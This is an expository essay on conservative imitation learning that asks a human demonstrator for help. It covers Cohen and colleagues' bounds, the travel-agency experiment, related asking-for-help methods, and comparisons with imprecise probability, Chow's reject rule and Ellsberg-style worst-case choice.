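The exponential comes from multiplying the factors 1 + θ over t steps. It contains x because s limits the sum of cubes only on average over all outcomes, and B could be a rare case in which the learner keeps asking for far longer than usual. If B has probability x, the expected sum of cubes given B can be as large as s/x. The bound on the overall chance of B must also include up to α/w for the cases in which the truth drops out.

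Cohen and colleagues' travel agency shows how much protection this gives. The agent has 17 possible actions, counting doing nothing. With equal prior weights and α = 10⁻¹⁴, as before, s is about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰, and its cube root is about 6 × 10¹⁶. Even for a single step, the bound falls below 1 only if the agent's probability of causing the event is below roughly

e^(−6 × 10¹⁶)

That number has about 26 quadrillion zeros after the decimal point. The probability would have to be below about e^(−2.8 × 10¹⁷) to bring the bound down to 1%.

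A less cautious α doesn't solve the problem. If α is one hundredth of w, so that the learner may lose the true hypothesis with a probability of up to 1%, the threshold for one step is still about e^(−3.2 × 10¹⁰). Better knowledge isn't enough either. Even if earlier training had raised the true hypothesis's weight almost to one, with α = 0.01 and 17 actions the threshold would be about e^(−849), or 10⁻³⁶⁹.

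Since θ never exceeds one, the factor 1 + θ can at most double an event's probability in a single step, and can multiply it by at most 2ᵗ over t steps. In the travel agency, this crude limit is tighter than Theorem 5's for any run shorter than about 6 × 10⁵⁰ steps. For a fixed number of steps, it also shows that the imitator's probability goes to zero as the demonstrator's does, which is the qualitative point of the theorem. Theorem 5's only advantage is that its limit grows more slowly with time, which helps far too late to matter here. The KL bound also helps too late, because doubling at every step already limits the divergence to 0.69 per step.

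These numbers come from the proofs, and the imitator may do much better. In 20 simulated runs of the travel agency, no client ever quit. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of a catastrophe to at most 1 + ε times the demonstrator's, for a small ε. The author who replied thought the approach could achieve this but hadn't proved it. He was 75% confident that the weakness was in the proof technique rather than the algorithm. He also acknowledged that no amount of data would bring his KL bound down to zero.

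### Actions she never takes, and actions she rarely takes

The guarantee is much stronger for actions that the demonstrator never takes. The imitator gives them zero probability as long as the truth is in the top set, no matter how many factors of 1 + θ accumulate. It can take such an action only if the truth has dropped out of the top set, and the chance of that ever happening is at most α/w. In the travel agency, this bound is about one in 190 million over an unlimited number of recommendations.

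This makes some of the worst mistakes in the example very unlikely. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a recommended restaurant lacks one. The demonstrator never recommends such a restaurant to that client, so the imitator almost certainly never will. The imitator can avoid this mistake without a list of forbidden recommendations, and without knowing that this one would lose the client.

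Real people seldom have exactly zero probability of doing something they are able to do, but there is still a useful limit on the risk if a single action does the damage. Suppose the representative's chance of sending a disastrous e-mail is at most one in a billion, whatever has happened so far. With the imitator acting, the chance at each step is at most two in a billion while the truth is in the top set. Over 10,000 e-mails, the total risk is at most 1 in 50,000, plus α/w for the chance that the truth drops out of the top set. The risk grows in proportion to the number of e-mails rather than doubling with each one.

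This holds only if the demonstrator's chance of disaster is low after every history the imitator might reach, including situations she would normally avoid. Suppose she is reliable with calm clients but loses her temper with angry ones. If the imitator makes more clients angry, a limit based on her usual behaviour no longer applies.

The limit also doesn't help when the damage comes from a series of ordinary actions. Suppose the representative offers a discount half the time, independently for each client, and thirty discounts in a row would ruin the firm. With her in charge, the chance that the next thirty clients all get one is about one in a billion. If each step could double the probability, the limit after thirty steps would be 100%, which rules out nothing. Theorem 5 is supposed to cover events of this kind, but it applies only to events far rarer than one in a billion.

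## How often must the learner ask for help?

A learner that asked the demonstrator to choose every action would match her behaviour perfectly and satisfy every guarantee so far, but it would save her no work. The guarantees are useful only if the learner also comes to ask less often, which Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues establishes. By this theorem, the expected sum of the cubes of all the query probabilities is at most s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³. This limit underlies the KL bound and Theorem 5. The theorem assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, but it doesn't need the truth to stay in the top set or the setting to be fair.

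### What a finite sum of cubes allows

The sum can be finite even if the learner never stops asking. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the learner would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first hundred million, and the total would grow without limit. If θ fell more slowly, as 1/t^(1/3), the cubes would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so the theorem rules this out.

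The theorem's limit on the sum also prevents θ from staying above any fixed level. Each step with θ of at least 0.1 adds at least 0.001 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 1,000 times the limit. As in the proof of the KL bound, the expected number of queries in the first t steps is at most t^(2/3) × s^(1/3), so the expected share of steps with a query goes to zero.

The demonstrator still has to remain available indefinitely because the training never ends, which Cohen and colleagues call the obvious downside of their method. The theorem also doesn't predict when the learner will ask for help. The learner might act alone for a year and then ask ten times in one day because a new kind of client appears.

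A low query probability means only that the hypotheses in the top set agree, and they can agree on something false. For example, the sales imitator with α = 0.5 follows hypothesis 1 and never asks for help, so it satisfies Theorem 1 whether or not hypothesis 1 is true.

By Theorem 3, the imitator's own probabilities converge to the demonstrator's, given that the truth always stays in the top set. The total gap between them is then θ, so the expected sum of the cubed gaps is at most s/(1 − α/w). Dividing by 1 − α/w accounts for the chance that the truth leaves the top set.

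### Why the top set comes to agree

Both theorems depend on Theorem 6, a result about forecasting. It concerns a forecaster who sees every choice the demonstrator makes and gives each action its minimum probability over the top set. The expected sum of the forecaster's squared errors, over all actions and all time, is at most (24/w + 12)/α³.

Cohen and colleagues begin the proof by averaging the predictions of the n heaviest hypotheses, weighted by posterior, rather than taking their minimum. They prove that the expected sum of this average's squared errors is at most 6/w + 3 for every n. The heaviest hypothesis always has at least as much posterior weight as the truth, so a top group that kept predicting badly would soon stop being the heaviest.

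The next step is to recover a single hypothesis from two averages. In the sales example, the first average contains only hypothesis 1, which gives answer A a probability of 0.7. The second is the weighted average of hypotheses 1 and 2, which is 0.633. Hypothesis 2 has a third of their combined weight, so its probability for A must be 3 × 0.633 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.5. If both averages are close to the truth, hypothesis 2 must be fairly close too, because its error is at most three times the error of the second average plus twice the error of the first.

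For a hypothesis that barely enters the top set when α = 0.05, these factors are 20 and 19. The argument works only for hypotheses in the top set, because one with negligible weight could be very wrong without noticeably changing the average. Squaring the factors puts 1/α² into the bound, and summing the errors of up to 1/α hypotheses raises this to 1/α³.

Unlike the forecaster, the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks. A disagreement of size θ counts as θ² in the forecasting result, up to a factor of |A|, but the imitator gets an answer only with probability θ, and multiplying the two gives θ³. Small disagreements can therefore last a long time. At θ = 0.01, the imitator waits 100 steps on average for an answer that might help to resolve the disagreement.

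The bound contains 1/w because the learner relies on a few leading hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues note that error bounds usually grow as log(1/w) for the full Bayes mixture, but as 1/w for a predictor that follows the single heaviest hypothesis. With 531,441 equally likely hypotheses, 1/w is 531,441 and log(1/w) is about 13. The difference is so large because leading hypotheses can fail one after another, many times, whereas the mixture already takes all of them into account.

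### Fewer than 500 questions

The travel agency example gives some idea of how often the learner asks in practice. At each step, the first client wants a restaurant with probability 1/4, and the second and third with probability 1/16 each. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own.

Cohen and colleagues ran this experiment 20 times with different random seeds, for 32,768 (2¹⁵) steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. The learner asked for help 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run. Requests arrive on 6 of every 16 steps, so each run contains about 12,300 requests, and the learner referred about 4% of them to the demonstrator. None of the 60 clients (three per run) quit, but a true quitting rate of up to about 5% could have produced the same result.

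A rough calculation explains the number of questions. Suppose a client wants local specialities one time in three, but under a rival hypothesis the rate is two times in three. Each "yes" doubles the rival's weight relative to the truth and each "no" halves it. Since "no" is twice as common, the rival's weight halves about once every three answers. Falling to 10⁻¹⁴ takes about 46.5 halvings, or about 140 answers. Three clients would need about 420. The actual number is a little higher, as expected, since each client has four features and the learner can stop only when it has learned the slowest one.

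Once the rival hypotheses have dropped out, the remaining ones agree about that client and the learner almost stops asking for help. Most of the questions therefore come early, so the 4% would have been smaller in a longer run.

Theorem 1 limits the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The cube of a probability is never larger than the probability itself, so the true expected sum over these steps can't exceed the expected number of queries, about 487. The limit is therefore more than 10⁴⁷ times the true expected sum. It doesn't restrict the learner during about the first 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps, because a learner that asked at every step would still be within it.

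The experiment is a favourable case, though, because the same three clients keep coming back with unchanged tastes and one of the hypotheses is exactly right. A sales representative who keeps meeting new clients would be much harder to learn from.

### The cost of a smaller α

A smaller α lowers the limit of α/w on the chance of losing the truth, but it also keeps more false hypotheses in the top set for longer. For the travel agency with equal prior weights, the trade-off looks like this:

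| α | Chance of ever losing the truth, at most | Theorem 1's limit | Questions needed, by the rough calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100 | 3 × 10³¹ | 230 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 in 190 million | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 420 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 in 190 trillion | 2 × 10⁶⁸ | 600 |

Making α a million times smaller multiplies the theorem's limit by 10¹⁸ but adds only about 180 questions in this example. The extra caution requires so few more questions because each answer cuts the weight of false hypotheses by a constant factor on average.

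The learner sometimes has to ask far more often. Suppose it has 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, and the truth is that the demonstrator always chooses A. Each of the other 999 hypotheses predicts B on a different one of the first 999 days, and A on every other day. If α is small enough to keep them all in the top set, then on each of those days one hypothesis predicts B while the others predict A. The minimum probability of each action is then zero, so θ is 1, the learner asks, and the answer eliminates one hypothesis. The learner asks 999 times in a row, even though its Bayes mixture gives A a probability of 99.9% on the first day.

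So in the worst case the number of queries has to grow at least in proportion to 1/w. The upper limit in Theorem 1 is far higher. A designer who relies on Theorem 2 to keep the chance of losing the truth to at most 1% has to set α at w/100, and the limit then grows as 1/w⁴. For the 1,000 hypotheses it is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Cohen and colleagues call the fourth power a weakness of their approach. They found only a roundabout proof and don't know whether a better rate is possible, so the true worst case for the 1,000 hypotheses could lie anywhere between 999 and that limit.

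They suggest reducing the problem through initial training, in which the learner asks for help at each of the first N steps. Its posterior after those steps becomes the prior for the analysis. If half the remaining weight is always on hypotheses that confidently predict the wrong action, each answer doubles the weight of the true hypothesis, and 19 answers raise it from 1/531,441 to near certainty. With the 1,000 hypotheses of which only one disagrees each day, 100 answers would raise it only from 1/1,000 to 1/900.

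Initial training thus removes hypotheses that go wrong early and leaves those that go wrong later. The argument is also informal, and the bound is still too loose to be useful. Even with w close to one, α = 0.01 and the travel agent's 17 actions, the limit is about 600 million, so the theorem wouldn't restrict the learner for that many steps. The travel agency experiment is better evidence that the rule can be practical, at least for simple and repetitive tasks.

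### Other ways to decide when to ask

Engineers have tried simpler triggers, all in environments that restart. In work reviewed by Cohen and colleagues, Zhang and Cho's program estimates its own error and asks for help when the estimate rises above a threshold. Hoque and colleagues modified it to keep asking until the estimate falls below a second, lower threshold. The modified program asks more questions in total but interrupts the demonstrator less often, which may suit someone with other work to do.

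*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a theory that needs neither restarts nor a Bayesian posterior. The learner describes each situation by n numbers, and it asks for help unless an earlier answer from a close enough situation supports the action it would take. This depends on an assumption called local generalization, which says that if the demonstrator's action is safe in one situation, using it in another adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks.

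Even with this assumption, they prove that asking at a vanishing rate is disastrous in the worst case. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many sections, each with its own safe action. An answer in one section gives no information about the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but a long enough run includes so many wrong guesses that catastrophe is almost certain, even though the demonstrator would have avoided it.

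This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the number of sections in the proof grows with the length of the run. With two actions and 50 sections, there are 2⁵⁰ possible demonstrators, and a learner that considers them equally likely gives the true one a weight w of about 10⁻¹⁵. Theorem 1 keeps w fixed as the run grows, so it eventually limits the queries, whereas the worst case of Plaut and colleagues makes the demonstrator harder to learn as the run gets longer.

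They get a positive result by restricting the demonstrator to a class of policies simple enough for ordinary online learning. The expected number of queries over T steps then grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring a logarithmic factor, and the learner's extra risk of catastrophe goes to zero as T increases. Plaut and colleagues lower the exponent to (2n+1)/(2n+2) in their 2025 work on irreversible dynamics. They also prove that a learner can earn nearly as much reward per step as the demonstrator while asking for help at a rate that goes to zero.

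Both papers assume a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, whereas the imitator of Cohen and colleagues can copy one whose actions are random and depend on the past. All three methods require the demonstrator's true policy to be in a known collection. Distances are easier to compute than a posterior over all programs, but the 2024 algorithm must still keep a weight for every policy in a large approximating set.

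A further result concerns an agent that pursues reward and sometimes hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove that it spends on the order of T^(2/3) × log T of the first T steps exploring under the mentor's control. It also defers whenever it expects its future reward to be too low. The expected number of these safety deferrals over all time is at most

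L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where −L is the worst reward the agent considers possible, γ is the factor by which it discounts each further step, and w is its prior weight on the true model of the world. This limit grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, because the agent uses its whole mixture rather than the minimum over a top set. But it grows in proportion to L, which has to be large for the agent to be cautious.

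The powers of T can be compared over a million steps:

| Method | Growth of queries | Share of a million steps, from the power of T alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | T^(2/3) | 1% |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | 10% if n = 1, 72% if n = 10 |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 3% if n = 1, 53% if n = 10 |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | T^(2/3), for exploration | 1% |

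When a situation takes many numbers to describe, the distance-based methods need far more examples before a new situation has a close neighbour. However, the table leaves out constants and logarithms, which can matter more than the powers. For the travel agency, the constant in the first row is about 6 × 10¹⁶. With Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule and γ = 0.99, the mentor would still be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

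The size of the penalty for a mistake also affects how often it is worth asking. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes a learner that must label points on a line, where an unknown boundary separates two labels. It can pay an expert for each answer or guess and risk a penalty. An adversary always puts the next point halfway between the closest points known to lie on either side of the boundary, so a guess is no better than a coin toss. Whether the learner asks or guesses, its total fees and penalties grow in proportion to the number of points.

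Under local generalization the same adversary would do little harm, because the points get closer together each time, and after twenty of them a mistake would do almost no damage. A Bayesian learner with a numbered list of possible boundaries would also eventually stop needing help, provided the true one is on the list. As the interval shrinks, it excludes more of the false boundaries, until nearly all the weight is on the true one.

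*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) studies a learner that asks a noisy expert for help and tries to find the best action, treating the expert's randomness as error instead of copying it. The number of queries depends on how many situations the learner can meet before earlier answers settle the later ones, and on how often the optimal policy reaches situations where the best action is only slightly better than the next. A sales representative who chooses A and B equally often would be hard for this learner, because her answers favor neither action. The conservative imitator only has to reproduce her proportions, so it has no difficulty with her if its hypotheses agree on the even split.

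*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers a learner that has nobody to ask but can abstain, and that already has a policy that works in familiar situations. If the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the learner can learn cautiously and its average loss per step goes to zero. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, the learner cannot safely find out by experiment where acting would be beneficial, and no such guarantee is possible.

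## Is it rational to act on probabilities one believes too low?

In the sales example, the learner thinks the representative will choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.61, 0.35 and 0.04, but with α = 0.05, the imitator acts on 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A Bayesian has good reason to find this strange.

The minima are a bad forecast by the learner's own standards. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcome, counting the action she takes as 1 and the others as 0. The learner expects a penalty of about 0.50 if it forecasts with the Bayes mixture and 0.57 with the minima. Under a logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the minima is infinite, because they give C a probability of zero and the learner believes C has a 4% chance.

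The minima also sum to 0.6. Suppose the learner treated them as fair prices for three tickets, one for each answer, that pay $1 if the representative chooses that answer. It would sell all three for a total of 60 cents and then have to pay out $1 whatever she chose, losing 40 cents. In dollars, that loss equals the query probability θ, which is 0.4. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many hold that nobody's degrees of belief should allow one.

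The learner would still use the mixture to bet and forecast. The minima are only part of its plan for acting, and they add up to one when the 40% chance of asking is included. Both criticisms would be decisive only if the minima were its beliefs. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has a harmless infection can order a test without being incoherent, but she needs a good reason to order it, just as the imitator needs a good reason to ask.

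### The minima as lower probabilities

In the established theory of imprecise probabilities, numbers like 0.4, 0.2 and 0 make sense as a summary of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that some philosophers and statisticians represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. The lowest probability that any function in the set gives to an event is the event's lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* is the standard treatment.

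If the top set is the committee, the representative's three answers have these ranges:

| Answer | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 |

On Walley's approach, a lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and an upper probability is the least she would sell it for. She would buy a ticket on A for up to 40 cents, sell one for 70 cents or more, and decline to trade in between. Buying all three tickets from her would cost $1.60 and return a certain $1, so the Dutch book no longer works.

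Lower probabilities don't need to sum to one either. The three hypotheses give "B or C" probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, so its lower probability is 0.3, but the separate lower probabilities of B and C are 0.2 and 0, which sum to only 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* calls such lower probabilities superadditive. The lower probability that she will choose some answer is still 1.

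For any claim X, the shortfall is 1 minus the lower probabilities of X and not-X. For A, it is 1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this measures how far the evidence supports neither X nor not-X. The philosopher Franz Huber points out that anyone who insists on a single probability function must hold that the shortfall is always zero. The query probability applies the same subtraction to the whole list of actions, and it is always at least as large as the widest range for any one of them.

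A range can be wide because evidence is scarce or because it conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased. This ambiguity is a problem for people who want to measure how much evidence they have, but it matters less to the imitator, because the demonstrator's answer can help in both cases.

A more awkward difference is that people usually turn to sets of probabilities because they can't justify any particular weighting of the members, whereas the learner has a weighting, its posterior, and could average at any moment. The encyclopedia concludes that if the average then guides decisions, the imprecision has no effect. If the weights serve some other purpose, the theory departs from orthodox Bayesianism as much as imprecise probability does. The learner uses its weights to decide which hypotheses enter the top set and then ignores them. The theory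 of lower probability explains what the minima are and why they aren't absurd, but it doesn't show that the learner should ignore the weights.

Having weights lets the learner avoid a problem with pure imprecision. Suppose a person is so ignorant about two rival hypotheses that her committee contains every prior probability from 0 to 1 for the first one. After any evidence that both hypotheses allow, her committee still contains every probability from 0 to 1, so she never learns. Philosophers call this belief inertia. One proposed remedy is to remove members that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. The threshold α similarly removes hypotheses whose posterior weight has fallen too far.

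### What an expected-cost agent would do

Orthodox Bayesians can be cautious without using lower probabilities. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a pattern instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that this rule minimises the expected loss from errors and rejections. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the system should choose a label only if the label's probability exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, that probability must exceed 80%.

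An imitator could treat asking as a kind of rejection. Suppose it imitates a representative and has to decide whether to offer a client a discount. Under hypotheses with a total weight of 0.99, the representative always offers it. Under the remaining 0.01, the discount is forbidden and she never offers it. A wrong discount costs H and a question costs c. Offering the discount without asking has an expected cost of 0.01 × H, so an agent that minimises expected cost asks only if H is more than 100c. If a question takes $5 worth of her time, the agent asks only if a wrong discount would cost more than $500.

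The minimum rule contains no H. Suppose for simplicity that a single hypothesis has the whole 0.01 and another has the 0.99:

| Cost of a wrong discount | Expected cost of acting | Expected-cost agent | Imitator, α = 0.001 | Imitator, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.50 | acts | asks | acts |
| $5,000 | $50 | asks | asks | acts |
| $5 million | $50,000 | asks | asks | acts |

With α = 0.001, the imitator spends $5 on asking to avoid an expected loss of 50 cents. With α = 0.05, it offers the discount even when asking would save $49,995 on average. The rule can therefore lead it to ask too rarely as well as too often. The imitator is also more likely to miss a doubt that many hypotheses share. If a million hypotheses split the 0.01 probability equally, the expected-cost agent adds up their shares and behaves as before, while the imitator ignores them all unless α is about 10⁻⁸ or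 less.

For a single doubtful hypothesis, the expected-cost agent asks when the weight exceeds c/H, and the imitator asks when the weight reaches roughly α. Choosing α therefore sets the same ratio between the cost of a question and the cost of a bad action for every decision. In the travel agency example, α = 10⁻¹⁴ corresponds to treating each bad recommendation as a hundred trillion times as costly as a question. If a question costs a cent, a bad restaurant recommendation costs a trillion dollars. Cohen and colleagues chose α to keep the truth in the top set, but a designer who uses it for that purpose can't also adjust it to the stakes.

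The comparison so far is a little unfair to the imitator, because it considers only one discount. If a thousand clients will ask for the same discount and the learner won't find out about its mistakes, offering it every time has an expected cost of 10 × H. Asking once costs $5 and settles whether to offer it, so a Bayesian who looks ahead will ask whenever H is more than 50 cents. The imitator also asks only once, since her answer eliminates one of the hypotheses. Its extra caution is expensive mainly when each answer helps little in later cases.

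Chow's rule has its own drawback when the demonstrator behaves randomly. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates rejections due to ambiguity, where the right label is unclear even with plenty of data, from rejections due to novelty, where there is little or no data. A system that requires 80% confidence would reject all the sales e-mails, because A's probability is only 0.61. It would still reject them after becoming certain of hypothesis 1, because the representative chooses A only 70% of the time. The imitator stops asking once its leading hypotheses agree on that 70%. However, Chow's system is meant to find the one correct label, so the contrast is partly due to the different tasks.

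### When nobody can put a number on the harm

An expected-cost agent needs to know the probability and cost of a mistake. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. This seems too strong. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a system that needs 80% confidence only has to know whether the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

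But rough knowledge is much harder to get when the stakes are high. If a mistake is 10,000 times as bad as a question, the agent must know whether the doubtful hypotheses have more or less than one ten-thousandth of the total weight. Weights that small can depend heavily on the prior. Cohen and colleagues suggest a prior for hypotheses that are computer programs, in which a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. Length depends on the programming language, and they see no clear reason to prefer one language to another. If a program needs ten more bits in one language, its prior weight there is about a thousand times smaller, before rescaling. An agent that minimizes expected loss might therefore ask if its designer uses one language and act if she uses the other.

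The imitator ignores such differences among hypotheses in the top set. This is only a partial defence of discarding the weights, because they still determine which hypotheses enter the set.

The size of the harm is usually even less certain, and the imitator can't estimate it because it models only what the demonstrator does, not the consequences. A designer could give it a probability distribution over H and have it use the average, which works if the average is finite. But suppose a mistake costs $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on without limit. Each possibility adds 50 cents to the average, which is therefore infinite. An expected-cost agent would then ask whenever any hypothesis, however far-fetched, counted against the action. It would need a cut-off below which it ignored hypotheses, such as α. Alternatively, its designer could put an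 upper limit on H, which many Bayesians would prefer.

Cohen and colleagues argue that if the demonstrator would never do something, "there might be an arbitrarily good reason for that." This is true, so her avoiding an action is some evidence that the action is harmful, though often weak evidence. A sales representative avoids signing off with a limerick as consistently as she avoids sending clients a forged contract, even though the limerick would do little harm.

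The case for ignoring H is strongest when a single mistake could do vastly more harm than asking a question and nobody can tell in advance which actions carry that risk. If a firm knows that a wrong greeting does no harm, it has no good reason to let the imitator interrupt people to ask about greetings. It would do better to use the minimum rule only for contracts and payments and let the imitator guess the rest.

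### Ellsberg's urns

Some economists think it can be rational to plan for the worst probability in a set even when the stakes are modest. Their main example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. A person sees two urns, each with 100 balls that are either black or red. She knows that urn A has 50 of each, but she knows nothing about the mixture in urn B. She wins $100 if she bets correctly on the colour of a ball drawn at random.

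Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this, because if it is below one half, the probability of drawing red must be above one half.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the choice by supposing that she has too little information to form one prior for urn B. She considers a set of priors, works out each bet's expected utility under every one, and judges the bet by the lowest result:

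value of f = the minimum, over all P in the set, of the expected utility of f under P

If utility is proportional to money, a bet on urn A is worth $50. If she considers every possible mixture for urn B, a bet on either colour is worth nothing, because the urn might contain none of that colour.

Their 1989 theorem shows that a person's preferences fit this formula if and only if they satisfy five conditions. Three are fairly standard: she can rank all her options consistently, her preferences have no abrupt jumps, and she never prefers an option that is worse in every state of the world. Their new condition, certainty-independence, is that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed prospect doesn't change which one she prefers. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, is that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either.

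She might prefer the mixture because it is a hedge. If she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from urn B, her chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. Judged by their worst case, the two bets are worth nothing on their own, but the coin toss turns them into one worth $50. Standard expected utility theory assigns no value to this hedge. Whether worst-case choice is rational depends largely on whether the hedge has value, and it isn't obviously foolish to think it does. But Ellsberg's choices also have other explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people apply a habit learned from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may well have rigged it.

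The minimum rule fits the formula if the designer scores the imitator by the share of decisions it makes alone, but gives it a negative score if it assigns any action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The designer then looks for the probabilities with the best worst-case score. With α = 0.05 in the sales example, that score is 0.6, and only the minima achieve it.

This also shows the most questionable part of the rule. The score penalises sending A one percentage point too often, which is usually a trivial error, just as it penalises sending C to a client who should never receive it.

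Someone who distrusts worst-case reasoning may still accept the minimum rule on other grounds. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper on the same model, calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its worst expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's. The imitator meets something like objective rationality, the stricter standard, since it acts alone only to the extent that the hypotheses in the top set agree. Where they disagree, it lets the demonstrator choose instead of assuming the worst.

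### Does asking answer the usual objections?

Worst-case choosers can miss a certain gain when they make several decisions in a row. The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But each bet alone has a worst-case expected loss of $10, so a worst-case chooser who considers them separately refuses both and gains nothing. Elga concluded that beliefs should be precise, arguing that no decision rule for imprecise beliefs could forbid refusing both bets. He later conceded that some can.

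Suppose she can also hand each bet to a friend who knows the coin's bias and accepts for her any bet with a positive expected value. If the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%, the friend accepts both bets and she gains $5. Outside that range, the friend accepts only the better bet, which is worth more than $5 on average. If handing over each bet costs $1, her expected gain is still at least $3. This removes most of the loss, but someone who considered both bets together would gain $5 without paying for help.

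Someone who judges each option by its worst case can also abandon her own plan. Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A ticket that pays $90 if a marble drawn from it is blue or yellow is worth $60. A ticket that pays $90 if the marble is red or yellow might be worth only $30, so she prefers the first ticket. Suppose somebody draws a marble and offers to tell her whether it is yellow before she commits herself. If it is yellow, both tickets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least one third, while the chance of blue may be zero, so she will want to switch to the second ticket.

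She can foresee that without the information she will keep a ticket worth $60, and that with it she will end up with one she now values at $30. By her own reckoning, she should pay up to $30 not to be told. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to do this, because free information can't lower the expected value of her best choice, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967.

The imitator can't choose to give something up to avoid information, because it never compares the value of knowing with the value of not knowing. It also makes no long-term plans that it could later abandon. But because it treats each step separately, it can give a sequence a lower probability than any hypothesis in its top set does. With α = 0.2 and only hypotheses 1 and 2 in the top set, the imitator itself sends A and then B with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, using hypothesis 2's probability for the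 first e-mail and hypothesis 1's for the second. Hypothesis 1 gives that sequence a probability of 0.21 and hypothesis 2 gives it 0.25.

Dilation is a stranger problem, in which a range of probabilities gets wider after someone learns something, sometimes whatever she learns. Suppose each client writes to the representative twice, and the learner knows that the representative is equally likely to recommend product A or product B the first time. Under one hypothesis, the representative always repeats her recommendation the second time. Under the other, she always switches to the other product. Before the first reply, the probability that the second reply recommends A is one half under both hypotheses. Once the learner knows the first reply, A is certain in the second under one hypothesis and impossible under the other. The range has widened from the single value of one half to everything between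 0 and 1, whether the first reply was A or B.

The philosopher Roger White thinks this is a sign that the theory is defective. If a person knows her belief will be completely vague tomorrow whatever happens, it seems odd for it to be precise today. The usual reply is that the range omits something important. After an A, the hypothesis that the client repeats herself predicts another A, and after a B, another B. The learner has found out how the two hypotheses differ about this client, even though the range looks the same in both cases.

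If an imitator can ask, dilation leads it to ask one question. Its minimum probabilities for the second reply are both zero, so it asks, and her answer shows which hypothesis is right. It can then handle every client alone. If the designer had hidden the first reply from it, it would have asked nothing and recommended each product half the time in the second reply. The overall proportions would look right, but half the clients would get the wrong second recommendation. The extra information is therefore worth having here, even though it makes the imitator ask more at first.

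All these replies depend on the demonstrator being able to answer. If she is asleep and the client needs a response within the hour, the imitator has to do something else with the leftover probability, and the objections apply again.

### Slow learning is a different kind of conservatism

Psychologists also use "conservatism" to mean revising beliefs too little in response to evidence. In a typical experiment, one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue chips, and another contains 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, putting each back before the next draw, and gets eight red and four blue. The odds that it is the mostly red bag are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or nearly 30 to 1, so the probability is about 0.97, but most people give a much lower figure.

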